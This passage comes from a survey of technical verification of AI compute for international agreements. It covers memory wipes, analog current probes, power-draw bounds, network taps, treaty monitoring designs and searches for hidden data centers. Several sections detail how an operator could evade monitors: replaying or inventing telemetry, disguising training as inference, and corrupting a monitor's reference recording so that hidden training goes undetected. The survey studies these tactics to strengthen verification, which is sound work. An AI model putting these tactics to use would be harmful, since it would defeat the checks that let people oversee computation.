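2. **Challenge.** The verifier asks for values from random locations and allows about a millisecond for each reply. The processor can compute about 40,900 hashes in that time, but recreating a missing value takes at least 65,536. A correct and punctual reply therefore shows that the value was already in memory.

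The sampling formula applies here too, with *f* as the share of memory that the operator has kept for something else.

From these tests, Amodo estimated that wiping one tray of Nvidia's GB200 system would take 43 minutes. Wiping the tray's disks as well could take more than 24 hours, because the test drive slowed to a small fraction of its advertised speed after the first few gigabytes. The operator must also wipe all connected devices at once, since data could otherwise move from one to another. Amodo expects to leave less than a gigabyte unwiped on each system. Across 1,000 trays, that could add up to nearly a terabyte, more than enough to hold the weights of a 405-billion-parameter model.

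A wipe shows that nothing remains on the chips, but not what they did earlier. It is more useful when the verifier also controls what data leaves the building. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes devices that hash all data passing through a cluster's external cables, so that a verifier can later demand to check any of it. An operator might still do undeclared work between wipes, but it would struggle to keep the results.

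Repeated challenges could in principle keep the memory full. *Notes on software based compute usage verification* works out such a scheme for chips that are supposed to be idle, and warns that it may contain major errors. Extending it to chips doing permitted work would require cryptography that is far too slow today. The notes also suggest the simpler alternative of putting the GPUs in Greenland and having an American and a Chinese technician set up each one together. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* argues that inference can be distinguished from frontier training because inference naturally divides into compartments and frontier training can't, and that a data center running frontier training would therefore fail the paper's tests.

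### Who works on training verification

Much of this research has come from machine-learning departments. Shavit was at Harvard, Dami Choi and David Duvenaud were at the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, and Houjun Liu of Stanford and Pratyusha Sharma of New York University did their work at Microsoft Research. Cryptographers have contributed most of the zero-knowledge proofs. *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) came from researchers at Northwestern, Google, University College London and the University of Illinois.

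The work needs expertise in both machine learning and cryptography because a mistake in either can make a verification system fail. Someone who has trained large models knows how much the results differ when a run is repeated faithfully, which operations cause the differences, and how much extra work a developer will tolerate. Without that knowledge, a researcher might write a sound proof about arithmetic that no GPU does. A cryptographer asks who chose the random numbers, when the developer committed to the data, and what someone could gain by lying. The early proof-of-learning tests worked well on genuine records but failed once researchers looked for false ones that would pass.

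Some teams divide the work between specialists. Peigné-Lefebvre works at the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab in Paris, and Nguyen and Wang are at Sorbonne University. In the Manifund grant application *Postdoc work on building affordable zero-knowledge protocols* (2026), the applicant plans to design protocols, look for attacks on them and write computer-checked proofs, while other people build prototypes and run experiments. According to the applicant, if the project fails, it will most likely be because every protocol they find either costs too much or can be broken.

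## Measuring computation from outside the chip

The operator controls the machines that produce training records, answers to memory challenges, and the readings of power, temperature and clock speed that a GPU reports through Nvidia's management software. Robi Rahman and Sabiha Tajdari used such readings in 2026 to recognize training with about 98 percent accuracy on nine types of GPU. But Gargiulo and Kulp point out in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) that an operator could invent these readings, or replay old ones from permitted work while the chip did something else.

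A verifier can avoid this problem by bringing its own instruments. An analog sensor measures physical signs of computation, such as current or power, from outside the chip, so its signal never passes through the operator's hardware or software. Engineers could add such sensors to existing data centers without waiting for new chips.

| Instrument | What it measures | What it can help to show | Main limit |
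|---|---|---|---|
| Power meter | Energy drawn over time | Roughly how much work the chips did | The energy needed for one operation varies widely |
| Current probe | Rapid changes in the current to a GPU | What kind of work the GPU did | Different kinds of work can produce similar signals |
| Network tap | Data passing along a cable | What entered and left a server or building | Gives no direct evidence of work inside a server |
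| Sealed logger | Stores readings from the other instruments | That nobody changed the readings later | Can't correct a bad sensor or a broken seal |

### How much computation a power reading can rule out

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, found that measuring power alone gives only a weak limit on the total amount of computation. Every operation uses energy, but how much depends on the number format, the chip's voltage and even the values it multiplies. The operator controls all of these, and a power meter measures only the total power used.

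Suppose the declared work could honestly take anywhere from 70 to 100 kilowatt-hours. If the meter reads 100, the verifier can't rule out that the declared work took 70 and something else took the other 30. In general, the hidden computation *C* can be no larger than

*C ≤ (U₁ + U₂) / e*

where *U₁* is the uncertainty about the energy for the declared work, *U₂* is the uncertainty about overhead such as cooling, and *e* is the least energy a hidden operation could use. The hidden work must also fit into the time the declared work leaves free.

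On Nvidia A100 GPUs, this limit was 116 percent of the chip's capacity in the worst case. (It can exceed 100 percent because a chip does some kinds of arithmetic faster than the kind used to measure its capacity.) The limit is deliberately cautious and may be higher than any real schedule can reach. However, the researchers did find a schedule that hid at least 41 percent.

The meter is much more useful when combined with other evidence. When the verifier could rerun the declared work under the same conditions, and other restrictions applied, the limit fell to 5.9 percent. That may still be too much for a very large data center. If the same figure applied to 100,000 H100s, hidden work equal to 5,900 chips running at full speed could go undetected, enough for a training run of 10²⁵ operations in about 20 days.

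### Recognizing training by its current

How the signal changes over time is more informative than its total. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a Rogowski coil, a flexible loop that measures changes in current, around the cables supplying one Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 open-weight language models and 25 other workloads, taking about 10 million readings a second. A classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and work unrelated to AI. It was right 97 percent of the time on models that were not in its training data.

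Training repeats a recognizable cycle of a forward pass through the model, a backward pass and an update of the weights. Memory speed probably limits the update, so the arithmetic units do less and the chip's power draw briefly dips. Inference involves only the forward pass.

Gargiulo and Kulp also made 680 recordings of training disguised as inference in four ways. They tested the classifier on each disguise after training it on the other three. It detected at least 99 percent of the recordings for three of the disguises, but only 48 to 88 percent for the fourth, depending on the model. Adding a rule that checked for the dip raised detection of the fourth to at least 98 percent. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 percent, so an operator would lose substantial training speed even if one worked.

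### Why less detail can be better

A very detailed recording could expose the operator's secrets. Researchers have used physical signals from chips to recover the structure of neural networks and even their weights. Kulp and Amir Nuriyev studied a related leak in mixture-of-experts models and reported in 2026 that knowing which parts of the network each token passes through reveals almost as much as the text itself. An operator might therefore reasonably refuse to let a foreign inspector record everything its chips emit.

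Telling training from inference doesn't take much detail. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier worked almost as well after they reduced the number of readings 256-fold, to about 39,000 a second. Most of the useful signal from AI work lies below 20 kilohertz, so a sensor could filter out higher frequencies before storing the readings. This should make it much harder to extract secrets, but the experiment didn't test how much a slower recording would still reveal about a model.

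The verifier may not need the recording itself either. A later experiment on the same type of GPU took about 200,000 readings a second at two bytes each, or roughly 35 gigabytes a day, and summarized each five-second window in 25 numbers. A sealed logger that calculated those numbers once a second and stored each in four bytes would produce less than 9 megabytes a day. The full recording could stay in the building, sealed by both sides, while the verifier held a hash of it. If an alarm went off, the two sides could open the relevant seconds together.

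The operator would also have to trust the logger, because an instrument that records a rival's chips could be used for spying. Both sides would need to inspect its design and limit what it could transmit. Gargiulo and Kulp expect such probes to need protection against tampering, access to the hardware, and probably continuous on-site monitoring.

### What a network tap adds

The current a chip draws can reveal what kind of work it is doing, but not which model it is running or what that model produced. A network tap helps answer those questions by copying the traffic on a cable without interrupting it. On an optical fiber, for example, the tap can divert a small part of the light to a second detector.

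The amount of traffic alone is useful evidence. The weights of a model with 405 billion parameters take up as much space as 200 million replies of 1,000 tokens each. If a building's only outside connection carries chatbot text, quickly sending out a newly trained model of that size would be hard to miss. Inside a cluster, the volume is less conclusive, because servers running large models also exchange a lot of data during inference.

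A tap can also hash the traffic so that it can be checked later by recomputation. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes a design in which both sides need to trust only analog components simple enough to inspect. The taps would be cross-checked and physically monitored. For instance, two devices from different suppliers could hash the same traffic, and a mismatch would show that at least one had failed or been tampered with.

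Recomputation has to be very precise to stop data from leaving inside permitted replies. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* argues that checks on inference would substantially slow training only if they met at least one of three standards:

- Proofs of work or memory that account for more than 95 percent of computation.
- Memory wipes every few minutes.
- Recomputation of outputs that leaves less than 0.01 percent of their capacity for hidden data.

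The author knew of no prototype that met any of them.

### A monitor fitted only to permitted work

A classifier like Gargiulo and Kulp's learns from examples of training, including any disguised forms its makers thought of. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (November 2026), Tom Kimpson of the University of Melbourne instead tried a monitor that learned only from permitted work and flagged everything else as suspicious.

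The experiment used a current probe on one H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of activity over several days. The AI work involved a small language model with 168 million weights. The permitted work consisted of reading prompts, generating text and sitting idle. The monitor worked as follows:

1. It divided the current into five-second windows and calculated 25 features of each, such as how strongly the signal varied at different frequencies.
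2. An isolation forest, a standard method for finding unusual data, learned from recordings of permitted work. It splits the data at random again and again. A window unlike the others ends up alone after only a few splits, which gives it a high score.
3. Separate recordings of permitted work, made on another day, set the threshold at the score that 95 percent of their windows stayed below.
4. The monitor scored a new window every second and raised an alarm when at least three of the last five were above the threshold.

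The monitor flagged at least 99.9 percent of the windows that contained prohibited training, including training disguised in five ways, even though it had never learned from an example of training.

For a more realistic test, Kimpson hid short episodes of training within permitted inference on a day whose recordings had not been used to build the monitor. The monitor detected all 188 episodes that counted, which lasted from about 5 seconds to 4 minutes. An alarm was already on when 47 of them began, and the median delay before detecting the others was 3.0 seconds. The monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

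An alarm shows only that the work differed from what was declared. The monitor signaled an alarm almost the whole time the GPU did undeclared work unrelated to AI. It also flagged training that discarded every update and so produced no new model. Kimpson compares such an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which starts an inquiry but doesn't establish a violation.

Learning from the monitored chip has a clear advantage. When Kimpson rebuilt Gargiulo and Kulp's classifiers from their published data and applied them to the new recordings, one version labeled every window of prompt reading as training, while the other mostly avoided this mistake but missed one of the disguised runs completely. A verifier would not have known in advance which result to expect.

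The results come from one GPU and one very small model, and nobody adjusted the disguises to defeat this particular monitor. In the hardest case, the lowest score for hidden training was only slightly above the threshold. A company serving dozens of models would have to record all of them, and the experiment doesn't show whether the monitor would still work with such a varied set of permitted workloads.

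### When the reference recording is wrong

The monitor depends entirely on its reference, the recordings that define permitted work. When Kimpson built a monitor without any recordings of an idle GPU, it signalled an alarm for 99.97 percent of the idle time. Such constant alarms make a monitor useless, but the verifier would notice the problem.

Other mistakes produced no warning. In one test, the isolation forest was trained only on text generation, but the recordings used to set the threshold also included idle time. The idle windows received high scores because they looked unusual, and this raised the threshold. The monitor then missed all 188 hidden episodes, but it also raised no alarms during permitted work, so during that work it looked the same as a good monitor.

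An operator could cause the same failure deliberately by doing some training while the verifier recorded the reference. The threshold is set above 95 percent of the reference scores, so it rises into the range of training scores once about 5 percent of the reference windows contain training. At that level, the monitor no longer caught the kind of hidden training that is hardest to detect, and it still raised no alarm on permitted work.

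The verifier therefore has to control how the reference is made. Someone must make sure that the operator can't train during the recording. The recordings should also cover several days, because a short reference from one day flagged 29 percent of honest text generation from other days. Nuclear inspectors who compare warheads with a template face a similar problem, since they first have to establish that the template is a real warhead.

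The verifier can also run some known training and check that the monitor flags it. This test would have exposed the monitor with the idle recordings in the wrong place, which flagged only 0.17 percent of ordinary training. But the test needs to include training that is hard to detect. When training had contaminated the threshold recordings, the monitor still flagged more than 99 percent of ordinary training but missed the hardest hidden run.

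### From one chip to 100,000

One false alarm every 8.8 hours is manageable for a single GPU. At the same rate, 100,000 chips with separate monitors would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour, or three every second. Limiting the total to ten a day would require each monitor to raise a false alarm no more than about once every 27 years.

The figure of 11,000 is very uncertain because it comes from a single alarm. A standard statistical estimate puts the plausible range at about 300 to 63,000 alarms an hour. The figure is also based on a GPU that was idle for 95 percent of the 8.8-hour test, whereas commercial data centers try to keep their chips busy. The monitor raised no alarms during inference, but the test included less than half an hour of it. Kimpson could therefore rule out only rates above about 6.3 alarms an hour per chip, or 630,000 an hour across 100,000 chips.

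Combining the signals could greatly reduce the number of false alarms, because a large training run uses many chips at once. The verifier could divide the chips into groups of 1,000 and investigate only when at least ten monitors in a group are in alarm at the same time. If each false alarm lasts ten seconds, an average of 0.3 monitors per group will be in alarm at any moment. If the false alarms are also independent, ten or more should coincide by chance only about once in 160 years across all 100 groups. A hidden run on 50 chips in one group would set off about 50 monitors, assuming they worked as well as Kimpson's.

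But the false alarms probably wouldn't be independent, because a software update, a new model or a change in cooling could affect every chip in a group at once. If the signals changed as much as they did between days in Kimpson's test of a short reference, around 290 of the 1,000 monitors could flag honest work at the same time. The verifier would have to record new references after such changes, and each new recording would be another opportunity for corruption.

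Pooling also makes the check somewhat less sensitive. With a limit of ten, hidden work on nine chips in every group would not trigger an investigation. That adds up to 900 chips, which at full speed would take about four months to complete a run of 10²⁵ operations. Whether this is acceptable depends on what the rules prohibit.

A sensor on the power supply to a whole rack or building would do some of the pooling physically and need far fewer probes. Kimpson cites a companion study in which a similar method detected training hidden in declared inference, but the study used simulated data-center power. Nobody in this line of work has yet shown that one real probe can monitor several GPUs at once.

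Following up most alarms automatically would also reduce the burden on inspectors. An alarm could trigger recomputation of whatever the chip had logged during those seconds. If that explained 99.9 percent of 11,000 alarms an hour, inspectors would have to investigate 11 an hour.

### Amodo's instruments and engineers

Both current experiments used an H200 owned by Amodo Design, a company that also appears in Perrigo's TIME article about the engineers working on verification. Its Side Channel Cloud gives security researchers access to GPUs with measuring instruments already attached, so a statistician like Kimpson can study a real accelerator without buying one and wiring it up. Because both experiments used an H200, neither shows whether the results carry over to another type of chip.

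Amodo, which is older than the field, started in 2013 as an engineering consultancy, according to Escape the City's *Careers at Amodo Design*. It has offices in Sheffield and London, and its clients include startups, universities, governments and philanthropists. Its mechanical, electronic, firmware and software engineers were used to building unusual devices for other people, which is much of what verification now requires.

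In the company's pilot recomputation system, network taps record the traffic, and a method called DiFR compares the model's outputs with recomputed ones while allowing for small numerical differences. Other engineers work on hashing network packets, analyzing power, designing taps and wiping memory. These are prototypes, and Amodo says it still needs companies and governments to tell it which claims matter most. For example, a tap built to check inference may need a different speed and storage capacity from one built to check training.

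According to its job advertisement *AI Verification*, Amodo Design develops prototypes on its own initiative and supports governments and AI developers that are interested in verification. It wants to make it inevitable that somebody builds verification systems, even if another organization makes the final version. The advertisement doesn't name a government or AI company that has agreed to use one.

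Amodo is looking for electrical, firmware, software and machine-learning engineers, as well as governance researchers, technical writers and project leads. A single instrument could involve most of these skills. An electrical engineer would design the probe, a firmware engineer would program the logger, and a machine-learning engineer would produce realistic workloads to test it on. Applicants can choose a specific role or send a general application that mentions their interest in verification and explains what they would add to the team.

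## Designing the monitoring of an international agreement

A current probe can flag training on a chip the verifier knows about, but it can't find a chip in an undeclared building. An agreement between states needs evidence about both kinds of chip, so its designers have to combine tools that fail in different ways.

### Three designs

Three long reports show how to design this monitoring, and each divides the problem differently. In November 2024, Scher and Lisa Thiergart of MIRI started from policy goals and asked which mechanisms could serve each one. The goals were to locate chips, to show that known chips weren't doing a large training run, and to show that a safety test was genuine. The second goal looked difficult. A verifier would locate the chips and monitor every site large enough to matter, but a state could cheat by spreading one run over many sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each.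 The verifier might therefore have to monitor fairly small sites too.

One partial remedy is for inspectors to restrict the connections leaving a group of, say, 128 chips, which requires no access to the operator's code. The group could still send out text replies, but not the much larger updates that groups of chips exchange when they train a model together.

Baker and colleagues divided verification by whether the operator has declared the work. For declared work, the verifier checks whether the models and outputs were produced as claimed and have the required properties. For undeclared work, it checks whether known data centers have unexplained capacity and whether hidden data centers exist. Their report describes six layers of evidence: security features in chips, network taps, analog sensors, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. A complete version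 of any layer could verify compliance on its own, so combining several would give the verifier backup.

Extra layers of monitoring help most when they fail independently. Suppose three layers each have a 70 percent chance of catching a violation. If they are independent, all three will miss it only 2.7 percent of the time (0.3³). If any deception that fools one layer also fools the others, they will miss it 30 percent of the time, as often as a single layer would. Baker and colleagues' layers rely on different things, such as the chipmaker's honesty, devices that both sides have inspected, and the loyalty of employees, which makes a shared failure less likely.

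Harack and colleagues made deliberately pessimistic assumptions: that training across scattered sites would work almost as well as training in one place, that algorithms would improve quickly, and that a treaty might have to cover secret military and intelligence work. Their design puts narrow-purpose devices on network connections to make commitments to all the traffic. The states also jointly build and guard a neutral data center. The operator brings its real data there and shows that the data match the earlier commitments, and the verifier brings secret tests. Only the results leave the building. A second version gets the commitments from confidential computing features that some chips already have. States could run both versions at once, so that a flaw in one wouldn't ruin the other.

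Harack and colleagues see more promise in new devices outside the chip than in new features on it. Nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. A simple network device doesn't need the most advanced manufacturing, so rival states could produce it together in an older factory.

| | Scher | Baker and colleagues | Harack and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule to verify | No training run above an agreed size | Rules on models, data and code when an operator uses thousands of chips for months | Rules on any computation in a data center, including secret work |
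| Evidence | Chip tracking and inspections, then recomputation, workload classification or restricted connections | Six layers, three technical and three based on people | Commitments to the work, checked in a neutral data center |
| Time needed | Inspections could start at once, but most other tools need years of research | People-based layers could come first; no date for the technical ones | Months for some devices, a few years for the system |
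| Weakest point | Training spread over many sites, and no computing site that all sides trust | Operators could probably get around the technical layers until researchers solve the listed problems | The neutral data center is still a proposal, and states must want to build it |

The estimate of months seems optimistic. It assumes a focused effort, and Harack and colleagues say that the cost and difficulty of installing the devices at scale remain unclear. More than a year later, the best-known recomputation prototype covers only one rack. But all three reports agree that people can provide some evidence before the technology is ready. Inspectors with enough access can replace some of the missing tools, and a whistleblower program needs no new hardware.

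The difficulty also depends on the kind of agreement. Harack and colleagues think states could already verify a deal to pool resources for a shared project. They expect rules for data centers to become verifiable within five years of serious work, but detailed limits on AI weapons to remain hard to verify even then.

### Checking a declared data center

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for an international AI agreement and found that the four with a strict cap on total training compute set it between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ operations. The lowest cap comes from a draft agreement by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI (2025), under which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict large training runs and dangerous AI research.

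In a hypothetical agreement with State B, State A accepts a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP and declares a data center with 20,000 H100s, which it says run chatbots. B's inspectors visit, count the chips and install cameras to detect any removals. Devices that both states have examined make cryptographic commitments to the network traffic, and sensors record the power use. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* recommends separating this collection of evidence from its evaluation. A random sample of A's records would later go to an isolated facility for checking.

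B then has to work out whether the unexplained capacity is enough for a forbidden run. At 40 percent of its maximum speed, one H100 would take about 28,900 days to do 10²⁴ operations, so all 20,000 could finish in about a day and a half. In a 30-day month, the data center has 600,000 chip-days. A forbidden run would use only 4.8 percent of them, so B has to account for more than 95 percent of the month's capacity to rule one out.

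A longer period makes this harder, because A would need only 0.4 percent of the capacity if it spread the run over a year. B could prevent this by ensuring that no undeclared weights survive from one month to the next, for instance through memory wipes and checks on what leaves the building. Power measurements with recomputation wouldn't be enough by themselves, because the 5.9 percent limit that researchers reached on A100s would, if it applied here, let A complete a forbidden run in less than a month.

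The level of the cap matters as much as the instruments. With a cap of 10²⁵, a forbidden run would take up 48 percent of the month, and even fairly rough accounting would reveal it.

B may never detect the run itself. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors can treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, and that a treaty can make the refusal itself a violation. Under such a treaty, if A won't produce the selected records, B has grounds to act without first proving what the chips were doing.

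### Finding sites that nobody declared

Even perfect accounting at one data center wouldn't show whether a country has another. Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, divide enforcement into three tasks: preventing violations at monitored sites, bringing every new chip into a monitored site, and finding existing hidden chips. They argue that as dangerous models come to need less computation, the search for hidden chips will fail first.

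Unlike the other tasks, finding hidden data centers has no last resort, because governments can't switch off a data center they haven't found. At a monitored site, inspectors can have the power cut. If tracking of new chips failed, governments could halt production, because it depends on very few suppliers. Only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory, and TSMC fabricates almost all the advanced processors.

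Sales records are the best place to start tracing chips. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It located only about 15 percent in specific data centers, partly because it looked only for large ones. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the remaining 4.5 million, but that around a million might stay unaccounted for.

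Satellites can help with large sites. A classifier built by Joshua Clymer recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample, which is enough power for about 10,000 H100s, and missed every one below that. The difference is mostly in the cooling equipment. How much this matters depends on how quickly a hidden site could break the cap:

| Hidden H100s | What shows from outside | Time to do 10²⁴ operations | Time to do 10²⁷ operations |
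|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Very large cooling plant | 7 hours | 9.5 months |
| 10,000 | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual for a building of this size | 3 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | 1 month | 79 years |
| 100 | Little; everything fits in a 12-meter container | 9.5 months | About 800 years |

The times in this paragraph again assume that chips run at 40 percent of maximum speed. A single site small enough for satellites to miss would take decades to reach a cap of 10²⁷, but could reach a cap of 10²⁴ in a month. Scher and colleagues' draft would therefore require monitoring of any group of chips equivalent to 16 H100s or more, since 16 H100s would need about five years to reach the lower cap. The drawback is that inspectors would have to look for clusters that fit in an ordinary room.

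Several hidden sites could also train a model together. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* says the largest successful decentralized run so far reached only about 0.1 percent of the scale of a frontier model. Decentralized training is therefore a small threat for now if the cap is high, but a larger one if the cap is far below the frontier.

The satellite figure also applies only if no state is trying to hide the site. If one is, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although they think the larger ones would be difficult to hide. Their 10,000-chip limit comes from one open study, and intelligence agencies may do considerably better.

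In the example, B would compare the number of chips that suppliers sold to A with the number that A declared. If the records showed 500,000 and A declared 490,000, B would ask about the other 10,000. Some might have failed, and A could show B the broken chips. If A's explanation didn't account for all 10,000, B could request an inspection at short notice or use intelligence and reports from insiders to narrow the search. If the two states had secured the supply of new chips, any hidden stock could only shrink as its chips wore out.

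Koopmanschap and Barten found that existing proposals pay most attention to monitored sites. They don't conclude that all researchers should switch to working on how to find hidden sites, because progress on that problem may be harder.

### Plan A and the division of computing power

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* described an agreement in much more political detail. The group earlier wrote the AI 2027 scenario, in which a race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) ends badly. In Plan A, the alternative it recommends, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. The group wrote the plan as a story to expose problems that a more abstract proposal might hide, and it doesn't predict that governments will follow it.

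Verification supports a central part of the plan, which is to slow development by restricting the computing power used for AI research. In a follow-up post, *Plan A* (Larsen, 2026) gives the group's estimate that a tenfold cut would make rapid AI-driven progress about six times slower, with an 80 percent range of 3.5 to 8. Larsen lists hidden projects among the main uncertainties and says team members had different intuitions about them.

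Larsen also discusses an objection from Tom Davidson, who thinks Plan A would leave a lot of "dry tinder". Companies would keep buying chips for permitted uses, and if the agreement collapsed, they could quickly switch them all to AI research. A version of the plan that limited the number of chips would reduce this danger. Larsen thinks it would also be easier to enforce, which fits with the advantage of counting physical objects.

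In November, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposed a way to check how companies divide the chips they already have. In its example, a company without restrictions spends 66 percent of its computing power on making AI more capable. A company that is slowing down spends 20 percent on this and 51 percent on serving customers. Each company would log the chip-hours, user and purpose of every workload, sort the workloads into categories and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would check them. The company would also describe about 30 randomly chosen projects it had classified as unrelated to capabilities, so that outsiders could judge whether the label was fair.

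The hard part is deciding what counts as capabilities research. Dean and Larsen include any work that makes AI more capable, even if it also improves safety, but admit they can't define it sharply. They also say the basic version isn't strong enough to verify a slowdown, which would give companies a strong reason to misreport. They argue that auditors could keep the error to about 6 percent with further measures.

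That figure is a projection that nobody has tested on a company that wanted to cheat. But an error of this size would matter much less here than under a training cap. If it means 6 percent of all computing power, a company that reports 20 percent for capabilities research might really be using 26 percent, still far below 66. In State A's data center, an unexplained 6 percent would be enough for a forbidden training run every month. A rule about proportions can therefore work with less precise measurements, although it allows more research to continue.

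### Whether to stop training first

A ban on all training is the easiest rule to state. Inspectors would then only have to confirm that chips were running permitted models. According to Lui, the verification plan that accompanies *AI 2040* recommends starting with these inference-only checks and adding verified training later.

The main reason is speed. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* argues that strict work or memory accounting, frequent memory wipes or very precise recomputation would each probably make training infeasible with current algorithms. It estimates that such measures would take about a year to install, and that developers would need at least another year to find algorithms that get around them. This would give governments about two years to develop better methods. Proofs of inference, such as Anthropic's, have also improved quickly.

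The estimate is based on the assumption that AI doesn't greatly speed up the search for new algorithms. But an inference-only agreement would leave the most capable existing models running, and developers could use them for that research. The two years might be much shorter unless the agreement also restricted what people used the models for.

There is also an economic argument for inference checks. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, a survey by a self-described nonexpert, notes that a pause today would probably mean shutting down data centers and relying on inspectors and satellites. Inference checks would let the data centers reopen, and a government would find a pause much easier to accept if its hospitals and companies could keep their AI services running.

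Lui warns against making this work most of the field's effort, but she doesn't object to the work itself. She also isn't arguing for an all-out push on training verification.

Her caution seems justified for two reasons. First, a ban on all training is a lot to ask of governments, since it would also stop developers from training medical models or fixing security flaws through further training. If governments accepted only a cap, tools that can only detect whether training is happening would be of limited use. Second, checking a cap probably needs years of research, so delaying that research until a ban begins would prolong the ban. Deploying inference monitoring first may still be right, but research on monitoring training has to begin well before anyone needs the tools.

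A complete halt also makes cheating more valuable. A hidden project with a few thousand chips might gain little while others are still developing AI slowly, but it could eventually take the lead if everyone else has stopped. An inference-only agreement would therefore depend more heavily on the search for hidden sites, the part Koopmanschap and Barten expect to fail first.

### What nuclear verification teaches

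*Trust, but P(verify)*, by Panda and James McKeon (September 2026), warns AI researchers against confusing two kinds of nuclear verification. The IAEA checks that civilian programs inside a state stay civilian. Arms control verification lets states check each other's compliance with limits they have negotiated, and it has no standard form. The 1987 INF treaty, which banned a whole class of missiles, came with very intrusive inspections, whereas the treaty banning all nuclear tests relies on a remote monitoring network. Routine inspection of every country's commercial data centers would resemble the IAEA's work, while one state's visit to another's data center is closer to arms control. Krawec's *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* goes through the agency's methods one at a time to see which could carry over to AI.

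Panda and McKeon describe definitions and procedures as annoying but critical. Under the INF treaty, American inspectors outside a Soviet missile factory could X-ray any container big enough to hold a banned missile, so they didn't have to judge anybody's intentions. A training cap needs similar rules for when a run begins, whether later fine-tuning belongs to it and which chips count. Scher and colleagues' draft partly addresses this by setting a separate, lower cap of 10²³ operations for training that modifies an existing model.

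States also have to decide how much error to tolerate. Panda and McKeon advise against planning around the worst case. The IAEA tries to detect the diversion of *significant* quantities of nuclear material in time for others to respond, rather than every missing gram. For A and B, the equivalent might be to detect any run above 10²⁴ operations before A can use the model, and to accept that some smaller runs will go undetected.

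Demanding more certainty can prevent an agreement. In Mark Daley's account of the 1963 test-ban talks, the two sides were only four inspections a year apart, and underground tests stayed legal. More inspections don't always provide better verification, though. One visit in which inspectors can select any record may be worth more than seven tours of the building. *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) compares the intensity of verification in past arms treaties, including the depth of inspectors' access as well as the number of mechanisms.

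The last lesson is to do the technical work before politicians ask for it. Amodo cites Project Vela, an American program to develop ways of detecting nuclear tests, which began in 1959, four years before the first test-ban treaty. In 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap the size of underground tests. In 1988, their scientists measured explosions at each other's test sites in the Joint Verification Experiment. The 1974 treaty came into force only in 1990, after the two countries had settled how to measure the explosions. An AI version of the experiment might have American and Chinese engineers test the same monitoring device on a harmless training run.

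Panda and McKeon propose an exchange between verification experts. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Safe AI Forum, November 24, 2026), Shih, Song and colleagues, who include Chinese and Western researchers, also look for ways to do research that both countries can trust. They examine how to turn broad governance goals into claims that can be checked. They describe oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification as complementary, and say the mechanisms differ in maturity and still need testing.

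Chinese participation matters for verification as well as diplomacy. Most of the designs described above come from American and British organizations, and a Chinese inspector could better judge a device that Chinese engineers had helped to design and attack.

### Is political will the real constraint?

Skeptics can accept that the technology would work and still doubt that it will lead to an agreement. Panda and McKeon say that the main obstacles to strong nuclear verification have been political and that the same will probably be true of AI. Harack and colleagues, who are optimistic about the technology, concede that AI computation will remain largely unverifiable if governments don't want to verify it.

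Recent diplomacy gives the skeptics some support, because neither the US-China dialogue on AI nor the proposed emergency channel requires inspectors to enter data centers. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to begin the government talks. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that the talks are vulnerable to suspicion about each side's intentions and about access and verification. In September, the two governments agreed to keep talking and proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026) described both the dialogue and the emergency channel as moving forward in November.

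Even companies in the same country find access difficult. *AISN #82* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed earlier in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models. Some experts would begin with less. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) recommends "AI safety in parallel", which he calls modest and pragmatic.

The Center for Humane Technology argues that nuclear agreements became possible largely because of technology. Rivals couldn't trust each other's promises until they could count warheads and tell a weapons program from a power plant. Harack and colleagues similarly say that new ways to verify missiles gave negotiators of the INF treaty more options.

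This reply goes a little too far. The Soviet Union had resisted intrusive inspections for decades, and it accepted the ones in the INF treaty only after a change of leadership and policy. But technology did shape what states could agree on. The 1963 test ban covered only the tests that they could monitor from a distance. Whether there will be a treaty seems to depend on politics, but the available tools help determine what it can cover.

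Technology can also make monitoring easier for governments to accept. An article in Lawfare argues that privacy-preserving computation would let the United States and China check each other without revealing secrets, which is an improvement on having inspectors look at sensitive equipment. If the skeptics are right that governments fear exposure more than cheating, a tool that reveals less may be more useful than one that detects slightly smaller violations.

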